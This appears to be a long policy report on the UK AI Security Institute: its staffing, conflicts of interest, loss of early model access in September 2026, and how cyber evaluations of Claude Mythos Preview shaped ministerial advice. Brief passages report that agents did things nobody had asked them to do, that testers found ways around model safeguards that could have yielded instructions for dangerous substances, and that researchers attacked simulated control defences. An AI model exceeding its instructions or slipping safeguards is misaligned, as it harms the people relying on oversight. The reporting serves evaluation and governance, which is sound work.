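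A small cleared team inside a mostly open institute seems the best compromise, and the UK institute is closer to this than the US centre. It works only if the cleared team tells its colleagues as much as it safely can, because otherwise the institute has two separate research groups.

### From "safety" to "security"

Some critics object less to the vetting than to the narrower range of subjects that accompanies it. When the UK institute changed its name in February 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches the social effects of technology, was alarmed that the government had dropped bias from the subjects the renamed institute would study. He argued that a narrower institute could leave many harms to people and society unaddressed, including some that the government had promised to tackle.

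The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, had already attacked the preoccupation with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argued that the debate about these weapons was largely hypothetical and drew attention away from how armed forces already used AI for surveillance and for choosing targets.

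Hersey saw the British institute's move towards security as part of a change in similar institutes around the world. The US centre dropped the word "safety" from its name four months after the British institute did.

When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name, he said that a government's main job is to keep its citizens safe. That is a fair defence of the institute's priorities, since only a government can test models against secret knowledge of weapons. He also said that the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with his letter to the Commons science committee, where he ruled out work on bias that the 2023 plan had included. But he was right about a large part of the work, since the institute continued its research on alignment and control.

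Birtwistle's objection therefore depends on whether anyone else has taken over the work on bias. A university can test whether a model treats women and men differently, but it has no agreement that lets it see a model before release and no direct contact with ministers.

AI Now's criticism has weakened in one respect, because models' hacking abilities are no longer hypothetical, but it is still a good criticism of what the institutes leave out. A body that relies on GCHQ and Dstl for knowledge, and needs their goodwill to get more, is badly placed to question how the intelligence agencies and the armed forces use AI. The institute could reasonably answer that it was never asked to do this, but then the job needs an organisation whose staff have the clearance to see how they use it and no reason to fear losing that clearance.

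## How do researchers and officials work together, and where do they clash?

At the UK institute, researchers and officials attend the same meetings and sometimes work in the same teams. Researchers run the experiments, and officials deal with ministers, money and the law. By most accounts they get on well, but most of these come from people who liked the work, and several of the writers were trying to recruit others. More critical accounts describe disagreements over speed, evidence, public statements and what counts as success. The best-known clash was in the United States, where NIST staff reportedly threatened to resign in 2024 over one researcher's expected appointment.

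### Mixed teams

The AI Security Institute's Chem Bio team may be its most mixed. The institute lists machine learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and "long-standing CB policy specialists" among the team's members. A test of whether a chatbot could help a novice grow a virus might need most of them. A virologist knows which steps are difficult, a behavioural scientist can design a fair trial with novices, an engineer runs the model, and a policy specialist knows what the government already does to prevent a biological attack.

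Other research teams rely more on officials elsewhere in the institute, such as the delivery leads and the Strategy team. The Strategy team had nine people when the AI Security Institute advertised for a strategy lead. It also gives the researchers what it calls "friendly scrutiny" by asking whether their work is having any effect.

Applicants for that job had to write a ministerial briefing of no more than two pages on a current AI issue. The institute encouraged them to use AI, then asked which model and prompts they had used. It seems to expect its officials to deal with technical work more often than it expects its engineers to deal with policy. A strategy lead must grasp technical material quickly, but the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* advert listed experience of working with policy, delivery or security experts as only "desirable".

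The researchers need the officials most when the law restricts an experiment. For example, a tester who checks whether a model will produce illegal sexual images may commit an offence if it does. The researcher can explain why the test matters and what it involves, but an official has to persuade ministers and lawyers to change the rules.

### Irving's two years

*Reflections on AISI*, by Geoffrey Irving, is the fullest first-hand account. Over two years, Irving's technical advice went from 80 per cent safety cases to 80 per cent broader questions, including the statistics of tests, forecasts of how AI would develop, and capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Officials' questions rarely fit one research specialism, which may be why Irving, as chief scientist, advised on so many.

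Some of Irving's favourite experiences were meetings in which experts in machine learning, law, policy and the civil service worked out how the government should engage with AI.

Irving had expected to give up safety research to advise on policy, and later called that expectation "a bad take". Irving now thinks people at AI companies overrate research that only a company can do, such as work that needs full access to the newest models. Irving credits some of the institute's good work to its position inside government, and some simply to talented people doing independent research.

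Irving's claim that good results reduced friction with government is plausible, but the essay does not describe any disputes or identify which rules became looser.

### What each side taught the other

Negotiating before working out the technical details caused the British government trouble early on. In 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that the leading AI companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that a small team in Downing Street then had to work out what this meant. The government asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy of it. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and relations became strained.

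The government soon found that it could run the tests it wanted through a chat interface, so it dropped its request for the model weights. Officials privately admitted that the request had been a mistake. An experienced researcher could probably have told them earlier which tests needed the weights. But the request may only have been premature, since Irving told TIME that the institute would ask again if it built a team that could use the weights.

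Researchers also had to adapt to the government's secrecy rules. Testers could not type classified information into a model running on a company's computers, so they asked about harmless viruses instead. Irving reasoned that a model able to give detailed laboratory advice about a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one. This compromise is sensible, but it cannot show whether a model could reveal a particular secret.

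The institute also teaches officials elsewhere in government. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser there, worked with a colleague to develop training on frontier AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

### Buying things and running code

Westgarth's *Accurate Maps, Wrong Country* gives the best account of slow procurement, though it describes DSIT, the institute's former parent department, rather than the institute itself. Westgarth spent a year there helping to carry out the government's AI plan. A proposal to spend more than about £5 million could need approval from nine people or bodies, including the Treasury and Downing Street.

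One such proposal was OpenBind, a project to produce data on how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. Only the national synchrotron, a machine that produces very bright X-rays, could generate the data. Even so, policy, legal and commercial teams spent months asking why the department had not held an open competition and whether the grant broke subsidy rules. Westgarth admits some of this scrutiny improved the project.

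The institute also awards large grants, so it has probably had to answer similar questions. Its connections to Downing Street may help. Westgarth found that one message from a special adviser to a minister could achieve more than six months of formal process, but that using this shortcut annoyed colleagues. Westgarth could take that risk because the secondment was short. A researcher on a two-year appointment is in much the same position, but a career official may need those colleagues' goodwill for another 20 years.

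The AI Security Institute has dealt with the limits of office IT by building its own systems. *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* explains that the institute's researchers need somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to record their use of companies' models, and computers to host models themselves. An ordinary office network blocks unfamiliar software for good reason, but that makes it useless for studying an AI agent that may attack the computer it runs on.

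The institute therefore hired engineers to secure a "largely greenfield cloud environment", meaning one built mostly from scratch (the AI Security Institute's *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer* advert). In July 2026 it was still recruiting for that team, which exists to help researchers "move fast, safely". Nobody seems to have published an account of the earlier delays, so the main evidence for them is how much the institute has built to avoid depending on other people's systems.

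### How much evidence is enough?

Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 3 of 20 attempts. The measured success rate is 15 per cent, but with so few attempts the true rate could be from about 3 to 38 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the model fails all 20 times, its true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. A researcher would want to run more attempts, but an official who has to brief a minister on Friday needs a recommendation by then.

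More testing would not remove all the doubt, because the testers may not have thought of the right test. Irving told TIME that the science was "not strong enough" to rule out all risks with confidence, and that some helpful experiments could only happen inside the companies. Researchers therefore cannot assure a minister that a model is safe.

The size of the problem depends on the risk. The institute can try to get past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons and report what happened. Irving contrasts this with the risk of people losing control of AI systems, where experts disagree about how plausible the threat is. Officials can act fairly easily on a test result, but on loss of control they have to weigh expert judgements that may conflict.

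One solution is to agree in advance on what a result would mean. In early 2025 the institute was working on "capability thresholds", levels of ability that could trigger stricter regulation. Researchers would then only have to say whether a model had reached the threshold, because politicians would already have decided what should follow. But the argument would then be about where to set the threshold, and a result with a range of 3 to 38 per cent could easily span it.

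### Speaking in public

Researchers are used to saying what they think in papers, in interviews and online. As civil servants, they can still discuss their science, but they should not campaign against the government's policy.

In the March 2026 podcast episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, from The Cognitive Revolution, Irving said that the theory of machine learning was still fragile and that current safety techniques might fall short. These are gloomy opinions for a government's chief scientist to express publicly, but the institute evidently allowed it. After leaving the institute, Irving went further in an interview that Reed presented, arguing that governments should slow the race towards superintelligence now. Irving thought agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough, but said, "None of the lab CEOs want to hear that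 argument."

It is unclear whether the institute stopped Irving from saying this. He may have argued for a slowdown in private all along, or come to that opinion later. But if a serving chief scientist had publicly told the heads of AI companies to slow down, it would have caused trouble for ministers, and perhaps for the colleagues who needed those companies' permission to test their models.

### What counts as success?

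The AI Security Institute promises recruits "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". It also says on the same page that the people who do well there "track what moves decisions and drop work that doesn't". Both aims are reasonable, but they can conflict because alignment research may take years to produce anything a minister could use, and most of its bets will probably fail.

In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung reported in November 2024 that the institute had tested 16 models and released dozens of evaluations for others to use. Two months later, TIME credited the institute for its testing but wrote that it had not yet proved it could use those tests to make AI systems safer. While a researcher could be proud of the tests themselves, an official would have to explain to the Treasury what the tests had changed.

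Even when something changes, it is hard to say who caused it. When the institute began studying how to control AI systems that may not behave as intended, no developer had such controls, so its researchers simulated the defences and then attacked them. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had systems monitoring their AI agents. Irving was pleased but did not claim the institute was responsible, and the companies had their own reasons to monitor their agents.

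Having too many aims would also be a problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute "highly effective" but warn it not to overstretch its technical staff, for example by becoming a research funder. The institute already funds research through its Alignment Project.

### "A startup in the government"

In 2024, Ilott and Leung called the institute a "cutting-edge start-up in government", and it still describes itself in similar terms. But most of its exemptions from normal civil service rules are for technical staff.

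| Ordinary civil service rule | Technical staff | Policy and operations staff |
|---|---|---|
| Fair and open competition for jobs | The institute can use an exception | Normally applies |
| Standard salary scale | An allowance roughly doubles base pay | Applies |
| Nationality rules | The institute can hire almost any nationality | Apply |
| Civil Service Code | Applies | Applies |
| Ministers set the priorities | Applies | Applies |

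The officials therefore work at a startup's pace on mostly ordinary civil service terms. The institute says applicants for non-technical jobs do not have to use the STAR format, a civil service formula for describing a situation, task, action and result. But in its advert for a strategy lead, it told applicants to prepare their examples that way, perhaps because the post was still in the department's general recruitment system.

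Wallich criticizes rules that still apply in much of the public sector. He told GovInsider that rigid promotion structures cause frustration. He also thinks hiding applicants' names, a well-meant protection against bias, can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills. In a field this small, interviewers who see an applicant's name may know which important papers that person wrote, but they will also know if the applicant is a friend.

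The comparison with a startup is weakest on independence. A startup's founders can usually change what the company does, whereas the technology secretary narrowed the range of subjects the institute covers in 2025. Ilott and Leung expected a new law to give the institute more "power and independence", but two years later the institute still had no legal power to make a company share a model.

### The dispute over Paul Christiano

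In March 2024 the US centre was four months old and about to choose a head of AI safety. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign because they expected Christiano to get the job. They feared for the agency's objectivity because Christiano had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Critics of effective altruism say it focuses on AI destroying humanity and neglects harms that people can already measure, such as bias.

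The objections were also about procedure. One source said that NIST had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without telling staff, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, reportedly chose him herself. Members of Congress from both parties had already criticised NIST in December 2023 for not announcing a competitive process for the new institute's research grants.

The evidence for a revolt is thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation", but did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quoted a later article that called the opposition a rumour.

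Raimondo, Christiano and Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's director, had not replied when VentureBeat published its article, and NIST does not seem to have answered the allegation directly. Officials responded by appointing Christiano in April. Raimondo said the centre needed "the top talent our nation has to offer" and that its new leaders were the best in their fields. The Commerce Department's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion*, noted that Christiano had started a leading project to test frontier models independently of their developers, which was close to the centre's own aim.

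No one is publicly known to have resigned over the appointment. Christiano was still in the post more than two years later, so either the opposition was smaller than VentureBeat's sources suggested or the objectors came to accept the decision.

### Measurement and guesswork

The dispute was partly about Christiano's beliefs, but it also reflected two ways of doing science. NIST lists "rigorous traceability" among its main skills. A measurement is traceable if an unbroken series of comparisons links it to an agreed reference, as when a shop's scales are checked against a test weight that was checked against a national standard. NIST usually consults widely when it develops standards and guidelines, and a method that changed every month would be useless to the companies that rely on it.

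A frontier AI laboratory has no such reference standard, because there is no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous a model is. Its researchers try a test, find that the newest model passes it easily, and write a harder one. They often act on results that a measurement scientist would consider preliminary, because the model would be obsolete by the time everyone agreed on the method.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, told VentureBeat that NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded" and that he understood why its scientists were apprehensive about testing for hypothetical risks. But he also considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that President Biden had ordered, and he wrote elsewhere that the order's tight deadlines called for quick hiring.

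Britain avoided this argument by putting its AI researchers in a new unit inside a policy department, rather than in its measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory. The new unit had no established group of scientists with a reputation for caution to protect. But it had to build its own scientific reputation, while the American centre could rely on NIST's.

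## Can people hired from AI companies judge those companies impartially?

A researcher who used to work for an AI company can usually measure its models fairly, because others can check the result by repeating the test. Judgements about what to look for and how strongly to word a warning are harder to check. Someone who still owns shares in the company, trusts old colleagues there or hopes to go back could be too lenient without noticing. Britain and the United States have fairly firm rules about shares, and looser ones about loyalty and later jobs.

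The UK institute also needs the companies' permission to test their models, a problem that no rule about individuals can solve. In September 2026 it lost early access to some of the newest models, apparently because the White House had asked the companies to wait.

### The rules

| Risk | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company | Staff declare holdings that their work could affect, and the department can tell them to sell | Staff commit a crime if they work on a matter that affects their own holdings, unless the holding is small or the agency grants a waiver |
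| Loyalty to a former employer | Staff must be objective and declare relevant interests, but there is no general fixed period for stepping aside | Staff normally step aside for a year from matters involving a former employer |
| Hope of a job there | Staff may need approval for a new job for up to two years after leaving | Staff step aside while they negotiate with a company, and face limits on representing it to the government afterwards |

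Both countries normally publish only the most senior people's declarations of interests, so an outsider reading a test report cannot tell whether anyone who worked on it owned shares in the developer or had stepped aside. The institutes could easily fix this by stating in each report how many testers had worked for the company and how the institute handled their conflicts of interest.

### Shares in a former employer

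AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares, so a researcher who leaves for government may still own a large stake in their former employer. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market in autumn 2026 at a value of up to $2 trillion, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. At that price, a millionth of the company would be worth $2 million. If a damning test result cut the share price by a tenth, the owner of that stake would lose $200,000 (about £148,000), slightly more than the top salary on the UK institute's research scale.

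Selling the shares is the simplest way to remove the conflict of interest, but employees of a private company can often sell only when the company arranges it. Until they sell, researchers have to avoid work on that company's models. American law exempts small holdings, normally up to $15,000, but only if the shares are publicly traded. It also lets federal employees who have to sell defer the capital gains tax, which would be large for someone with $2 million of shares that were once worth very little.

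The best-known British case is Ian Hogarth, who became chair of the government's Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023. He had invested in dozens of AI start-ups, including Anthropic, whose models the taskforce would test. He reportedly agreed to sell his personal stakes in companies that build foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. Selling those stakes would remove the most direct conflict of interest, because he would no longer gain when one company's model did well.

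Smaller conflicts of interest would have remained. Hogarth was also a partner in a venture capital firm, and government policy on AI could affect almost any start-up that uses it. He also still knew the founders he had backed. But his investments had not stopped him from criticising the industry. Two months before his appointment, he argued in the Financial Times that companies should slow the race towards what he called "God-like AI".

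### Old colleagues and shared assumptions

Paul Christiano's tie to Anthropic was different. He belonged to the trust that helps choose the company's board until April 2024, when he left to join the US centre. Trustees do not own shares, so Christiano had nothing to sell, but he had spent months thinking about what was good for Anthropic. The American one-year rule exists for relationships like this. An agency can still let someone take part if its need for their expertise outweighs concern about the appearance of bias, and a small centre with few specialists will often be tempted to.

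A year may loosen personal loyalties, but it does little to change shared assumptions. People who trained at the same few companies tend to agree on which dangers matter and what makes a good test. If they all learned to measure hacking ability in the same way, they may all miss the same thing without anyone breaking a rule. The NIST staff who reportedly objected to Christiano were worried about his beliefs, which registers of interests don't cover.

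Former employees can also be unusually harsh critics. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In October a Commons committee heard from former staff of the same two companies who had left over safety. If someone like Coxon joined an institute, Anthropic could reasonably worry about bias against it. The White House apparently objected to Collin Burns because he had worked for Anthropic. That objection was cruder than any of these rules, since it disqualified him from the whole job instead of only from tests of one company.

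The best protection is probably a team with mixed backgrounds. Former staff of rival companies, academics and a virologist who has never worked in technology are less likely to share the same blind spot. The UK institute's chemical and biological team already has roughly this mix.

### The next job

Many researchers join the UK institute for a "tour of duty", often on two-year contracts, so some will be thinking about their next employer while they test its models. British civil servants have to apply for approval to take a new job if, for example, they have dealt with the new employer officially or seen its competitors' commercial secrets. Someone who tests unreleased models may well have done both. The department can impose a waiting period or forbid the person to lobby the government. The Civil Service Commission took over the most senior cases in October 2025, and departments decide the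 rest.

In the United States, a government tester who starts negotiating a job with OpenAI must stop working on matters that affect OpenAI. The tester can normally start at the company the day after leaving government. They may never represent it to the government on a specific matter they handled in office, such as a testing agreement, but they can work on its models behind the scenes.

Both sets of rules suit lobbyists better than engineers. Companies value engineers mainly for their skill, which a ban on lobbying does not restrict. The rules also don't cover a tester who has not yet applied for a job at a company but wants to stay on good terms with it. Wanting this need not make the tester lenient, though, because AI companies hire people to attack their own models, and finding a serious flaw in one is a good way to impress them.

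Matt Clifford, the prime minister's AI adviser before Jade Leung, is a recent test of the British approach. In 2026 he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister. She asked what assessment the government had made before letting him keep both roles, and whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by stepping aside from particular decisions. Clifford did not work for the institute, but the second question applies there too, because a chair who steps aside whenever Anthropic is involved could miss much of the institute's most important work.

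### The model Anthropic withheld

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September 2026. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not submitted it to the UK institute, although American testing bodies had received it. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic said at launch that the model was available only to some American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

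The news caused alarm in Britain. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported worries that only the US government would get to review frontier models. Britain had already had a warning in June, when the US government temporarily stopped foreigners from using two earlier Anthropic models.

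Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said he had given the AI minister a seat in cabinet but, as reported, he did not explain why the institute had gone without the model. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release the previous week.

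A fuller explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to three models the companies had launched two days earlier. A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House also wanted to make sure American systems were secure first.

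The official's account fits Mythos 5.1 well, and Anthropic's announcement mentioned coordination with the US government. It fits GPT-6 Astra less well, since the institute tested that model before release. American officials may have finished with it sooner, though. The White House therefore probably had a large part in the decision about Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic has not confirmed that it was following a request.

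The White House then reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give the institute early access. Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that pre-release testing would continue. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that he was "very confident" about access to the latest models but would not promise that it would last, because Britain relied on technology that others owned.

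Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it lasted 40 days. Neither Narayan's reported comments nor the accounts of the reversal make clear whether the institute ever received that model.

### Does dependence make testers cautious?

The institute's access to unreleased models is a large part of its value to ministers and its appeal to researchers. Everyone at the institute knows that a company that disliked a report could refuse to share its next model, so the company would not have to make a threat. A team leader might soften a sentence or leave a weak but worrying result out of the public version, and might sincerely believe that keeping access matters more than stating one finding bluntly.

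The institute can reasonably reply that its testers have found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they have examined and have published some of them. They have also caught AI agents doing things nobody had asked them to do. In its November letter to the prime minister, the institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times. The institute probably would not have put that in a letter it expected to become public if it were afraid of the companies.

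A finding that every system has flaws does not embarrass any one company. It would be a tougher test of independence to report that one company's model was much worse than its rivals', and to publish that over the company's objections. There is no famous example of this, but testers may have had no such result to publish, so the lack of one is weak evidence about their courage.

The events of September do not settle the argument either. They confirmed that the institute can lose access to models overnight, but nothing suggests that it lost access because it had criticised anyone. If the request came from Washington, the institute would have lost access even if it had been more flattering to the companies. Testers might even become a little bolder after seeing that politeness did not protect their access.

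Companies also have reasons to stay. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, points out that they get a useful service for free, and that the institute's evaluation of the original Mythos emphasised its increased abilities as much as its risks. But he expects those reasons to weaken as models become more dangerous. Once the institute has told a company about a new risk, the company can no longer claim ignorance if someone sues it for negligence, so its lawyers might prefer not to ask the institute about risks.

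The US centre also relies on voluntary agreements, and Axios reported in May that it had updated the ones it first made with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Its position is stronger because a company that refuses must deal with a government that controls its exports, and the centre's testers have more to fear from the White House than from the companies.

### Would legal powers help?

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the companies developing the most powerful models. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the AI Security Institute would get binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, but did not answer yes or no.

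The government has since used firmer language. In a September 2026 letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration, and in an October speech Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with the institute that month, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's rules. Burnham then told MPs that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should be able to check how developers manage risks, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).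 None of these statements commits the government to compulsory access.

Parliament could give the power to the institute. Its researchers would then be more like the factory inspectors Narayan admires. They would need to keep evidence that could survive a legal challenge, give companies a chance to respond, and probably accept stricter rules about shares and later employment. They would also need more lawyers. Company engineers now discuss half-understood problems with the testers, but they might start sending only what the law required.

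Ritchie would avoid this by creating a separate regulator, with strict limits on what the institute could tell it. He compares the institute to a fire alarm, which needs sprinklers and fire exits too. Researchers could go on working much as they do now, and he notes that companies already trust the institute not to pass their secrets to existing regulators. But if the limits forbid a researcher who finds something truly dangerous from telling the regulator, the regulator won't know to act. If there are many exceptions, companies will treat every conversation with the institute as a conversation with the regulator. A narrow exception for serious and immediate danger seems the best answer, provided that someone other than the researcher decides when it applies.

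Embedding testers inside the companies, as Burnham suggested, would give them the best view of how models are made. It would also bring back the problem of loyalty, because they would spend every day with the people they were judging. Bank supervisors face the same risk, and American law bars the senior examiners of a particular bank from taking paid work there for a year after they leave the regulator. An AI institute could copy that rule and move its testers between companies every year or two, though the jobs might be harder to fill.

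A British law would not have solved the problem of September 2026. Parliament could ban a company from selling a model in Britain until the institute has tested it, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it had no British sales to lose. If Parliament had instead demanded the model while the White House asked Anthropic to hold it back, Anthropic, as an American company, would most likely have obeyed the White House.

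## How do test results become advice to British ministers?

The UK institute's researchers test a model and record the results. The institute's policy officials and directors turn these into advice, and ministers or another agency decide how to act on it. In the best-documented cases, which concern hacking, that agency is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The tests and the government's public response are fairly easy to trace, but the government has published very little about the discussions in between.

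### From access to action

| Step | Who does it | How well documented |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | The director and officials, by agreement with the developer | The agreements are documented, the negotiations are not |
| Choosing the tests | Researchers, with advice from the NCSC on recent cyber tests | Documented |
| Running the tests and judging the uncertainty | Researchers | Documented |
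| Checking the findings inside the institute | Probably senior researchers, the Strategy team and the directors | Inferred |
| Telling the developer | Probably the researchers who ran the tests | The feedback is documented, who gives it is partly inferred |
| Briefing officials and ministers | The directors and probably the Strategy team | Partly documented |
| Acting on the advice | Ministers, the NCSC and regulators | Documented |

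The steps can overlap. A director who hears something alarming is unlikely to wait for a finished report before telling a minister.

Once a developer has agreed to share a model, the researchers choose the tests. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how they used to adapt public "capture the flag" challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. These challenges are easy to mark but don't look much like real attacks, so the researchers began building cyber ranges (simulated computer networks) based on models of who might cause harm and how. Officials can help at this stage, because the intelligence agencies know more than the researchers about which attackers the government fears.

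No public account describes how the institute checks a finding before sharing it outside. Senior researchers probably look for mistakes in the test, since one badly configured computer can make a model seem more dangerous than it is. The Strategy team probably asks what a minister could do with the result, and the directors probably approve the wording.

The evidence for feedback to developers is better. Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in March, that the institute had found "a large number" of weaknesses that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. He did not give the number or any examples.

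A developer can also decline to fix a fault, or fix only part of it. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their launch. The peer said that some of these could have let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances, but that Anthropic went ahead with the release. The minister did not dispute this, and replied that the institute had tested both models and that the government had worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators. The government had no power to delay the release, so it could only warn the people it might harm.

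Narayan told Parliament that the institute shares what it learns with other departments to help them protect critical infrastructure. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he had seen "many examples" of technical research informing important policy choices, but that much of this happened out of public view. The Strategy team probably writes most of the institute's briefings, since its lead is responsible for general advice to ministers.

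### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Six days later, AISI published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The researchers first gave Mythos a set of capture-the-flag challenges. It succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests only one skill, while a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across many computers.

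For that they used The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be between about 7 and 65 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The average number of steps is more informative, because it also reflects how far Mythos got when it failed.

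Mythos did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the researchers learned little about whether it could have attacked the equipment.

The researchers told Mythos to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the researchers did not penalize Mythos for actions that would set off an alarm. They concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside, but wrote that they "cannot say for sure" whether it could attack well-defended ones.

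### What ministers told business leaders

Two days after the institute published its results, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, cited them in an open letter to British business leaders. In the letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), they warned that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that used to require rare expertise.

According to the letter, the abilities of frontier models were doubling every four months. AISI later gave its own version in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which describes an internal estimate from February and differs from the letter in several ways.

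| Subject | The institute | The ministers' letter |
|---|---|---|
| How good Mythos is | "a step up over previous frontier models" | "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model tested before |
| What is doubling | The length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone, in a "narrow cyber suite" of tests | "frontier model capabilities" |
| How fast | Every 4.7 months since late 2024; an earlier estimate was 8 months | Every 4 months, compared with 8 previously |
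| Attacks on well-defended systems | Uncertain | Not mentioned |

The description of Mythos is fair, since no earlier model had completed the simulated attack. The phrase "frontier model capabilities" is the most misleading. A business leader could reasonably take it to mean that AI was becoming twice as good at everything every four months, but the institute had measured only hacking, and only on one set of tasks.

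The change from 4.7 months to 4 makes a large difference over time. The length of a task grows about sixfold in a year if it doubles every 4.7 months, and eightfold if it doubles every 4 months.

The ministers may have had a newer estimate that took Mythos into account. AISI wrote afterwards that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both "substantially exceeded" the earlier trends, but that it was unclear whether this was the start of a faster trend. The four-month figure may therefore prove more accurate than 4.7 months, but the ministers stated it with more confidence than the researchers did.

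Somebody at the institute may have supplied part of the text, since Kendall and Jarvis compared Mythos with "any model we have previously assessed", which is what a tester would write. But nobody has said whether a researcher saw the final draft. A researcher who did could easily have replaced "frontier model capabilities" with "the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete".

The missing caveats probably did little harm to most readers of the letter. The institute had shown that Mythos could attack weakly defended companies, and the ministers were asking companies to strengthen weak defences. They also wrote that attackers "go where defences are weakest", which is consistent with the tests. The caveats would matter more to a bank with good defences, or to a minister deciding whether to restrict a model.

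### Old advice, made more urgent

Kendall and Jarvis asked companies to discuss cyber security at board level, get certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme and sign up for the NCSC's free Early Warning service. They acknowledged that the government already recommended these measures against ordinary hackers. The test of Mythos gave companies a new reason to follow existing advice.

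The institute's researchers had already referred readers to Cyber Essentials in their evaluation. They had also recently written a joint blog post with the NCSC on how defenders could prepare for frontier AI and use it themselves. The two bodies were therefore working on this before the Mythos results came out, so the test can't be credited with all the guidance that followed. In June the minister in the Lords said that many basic protections would also make the new models less effective.

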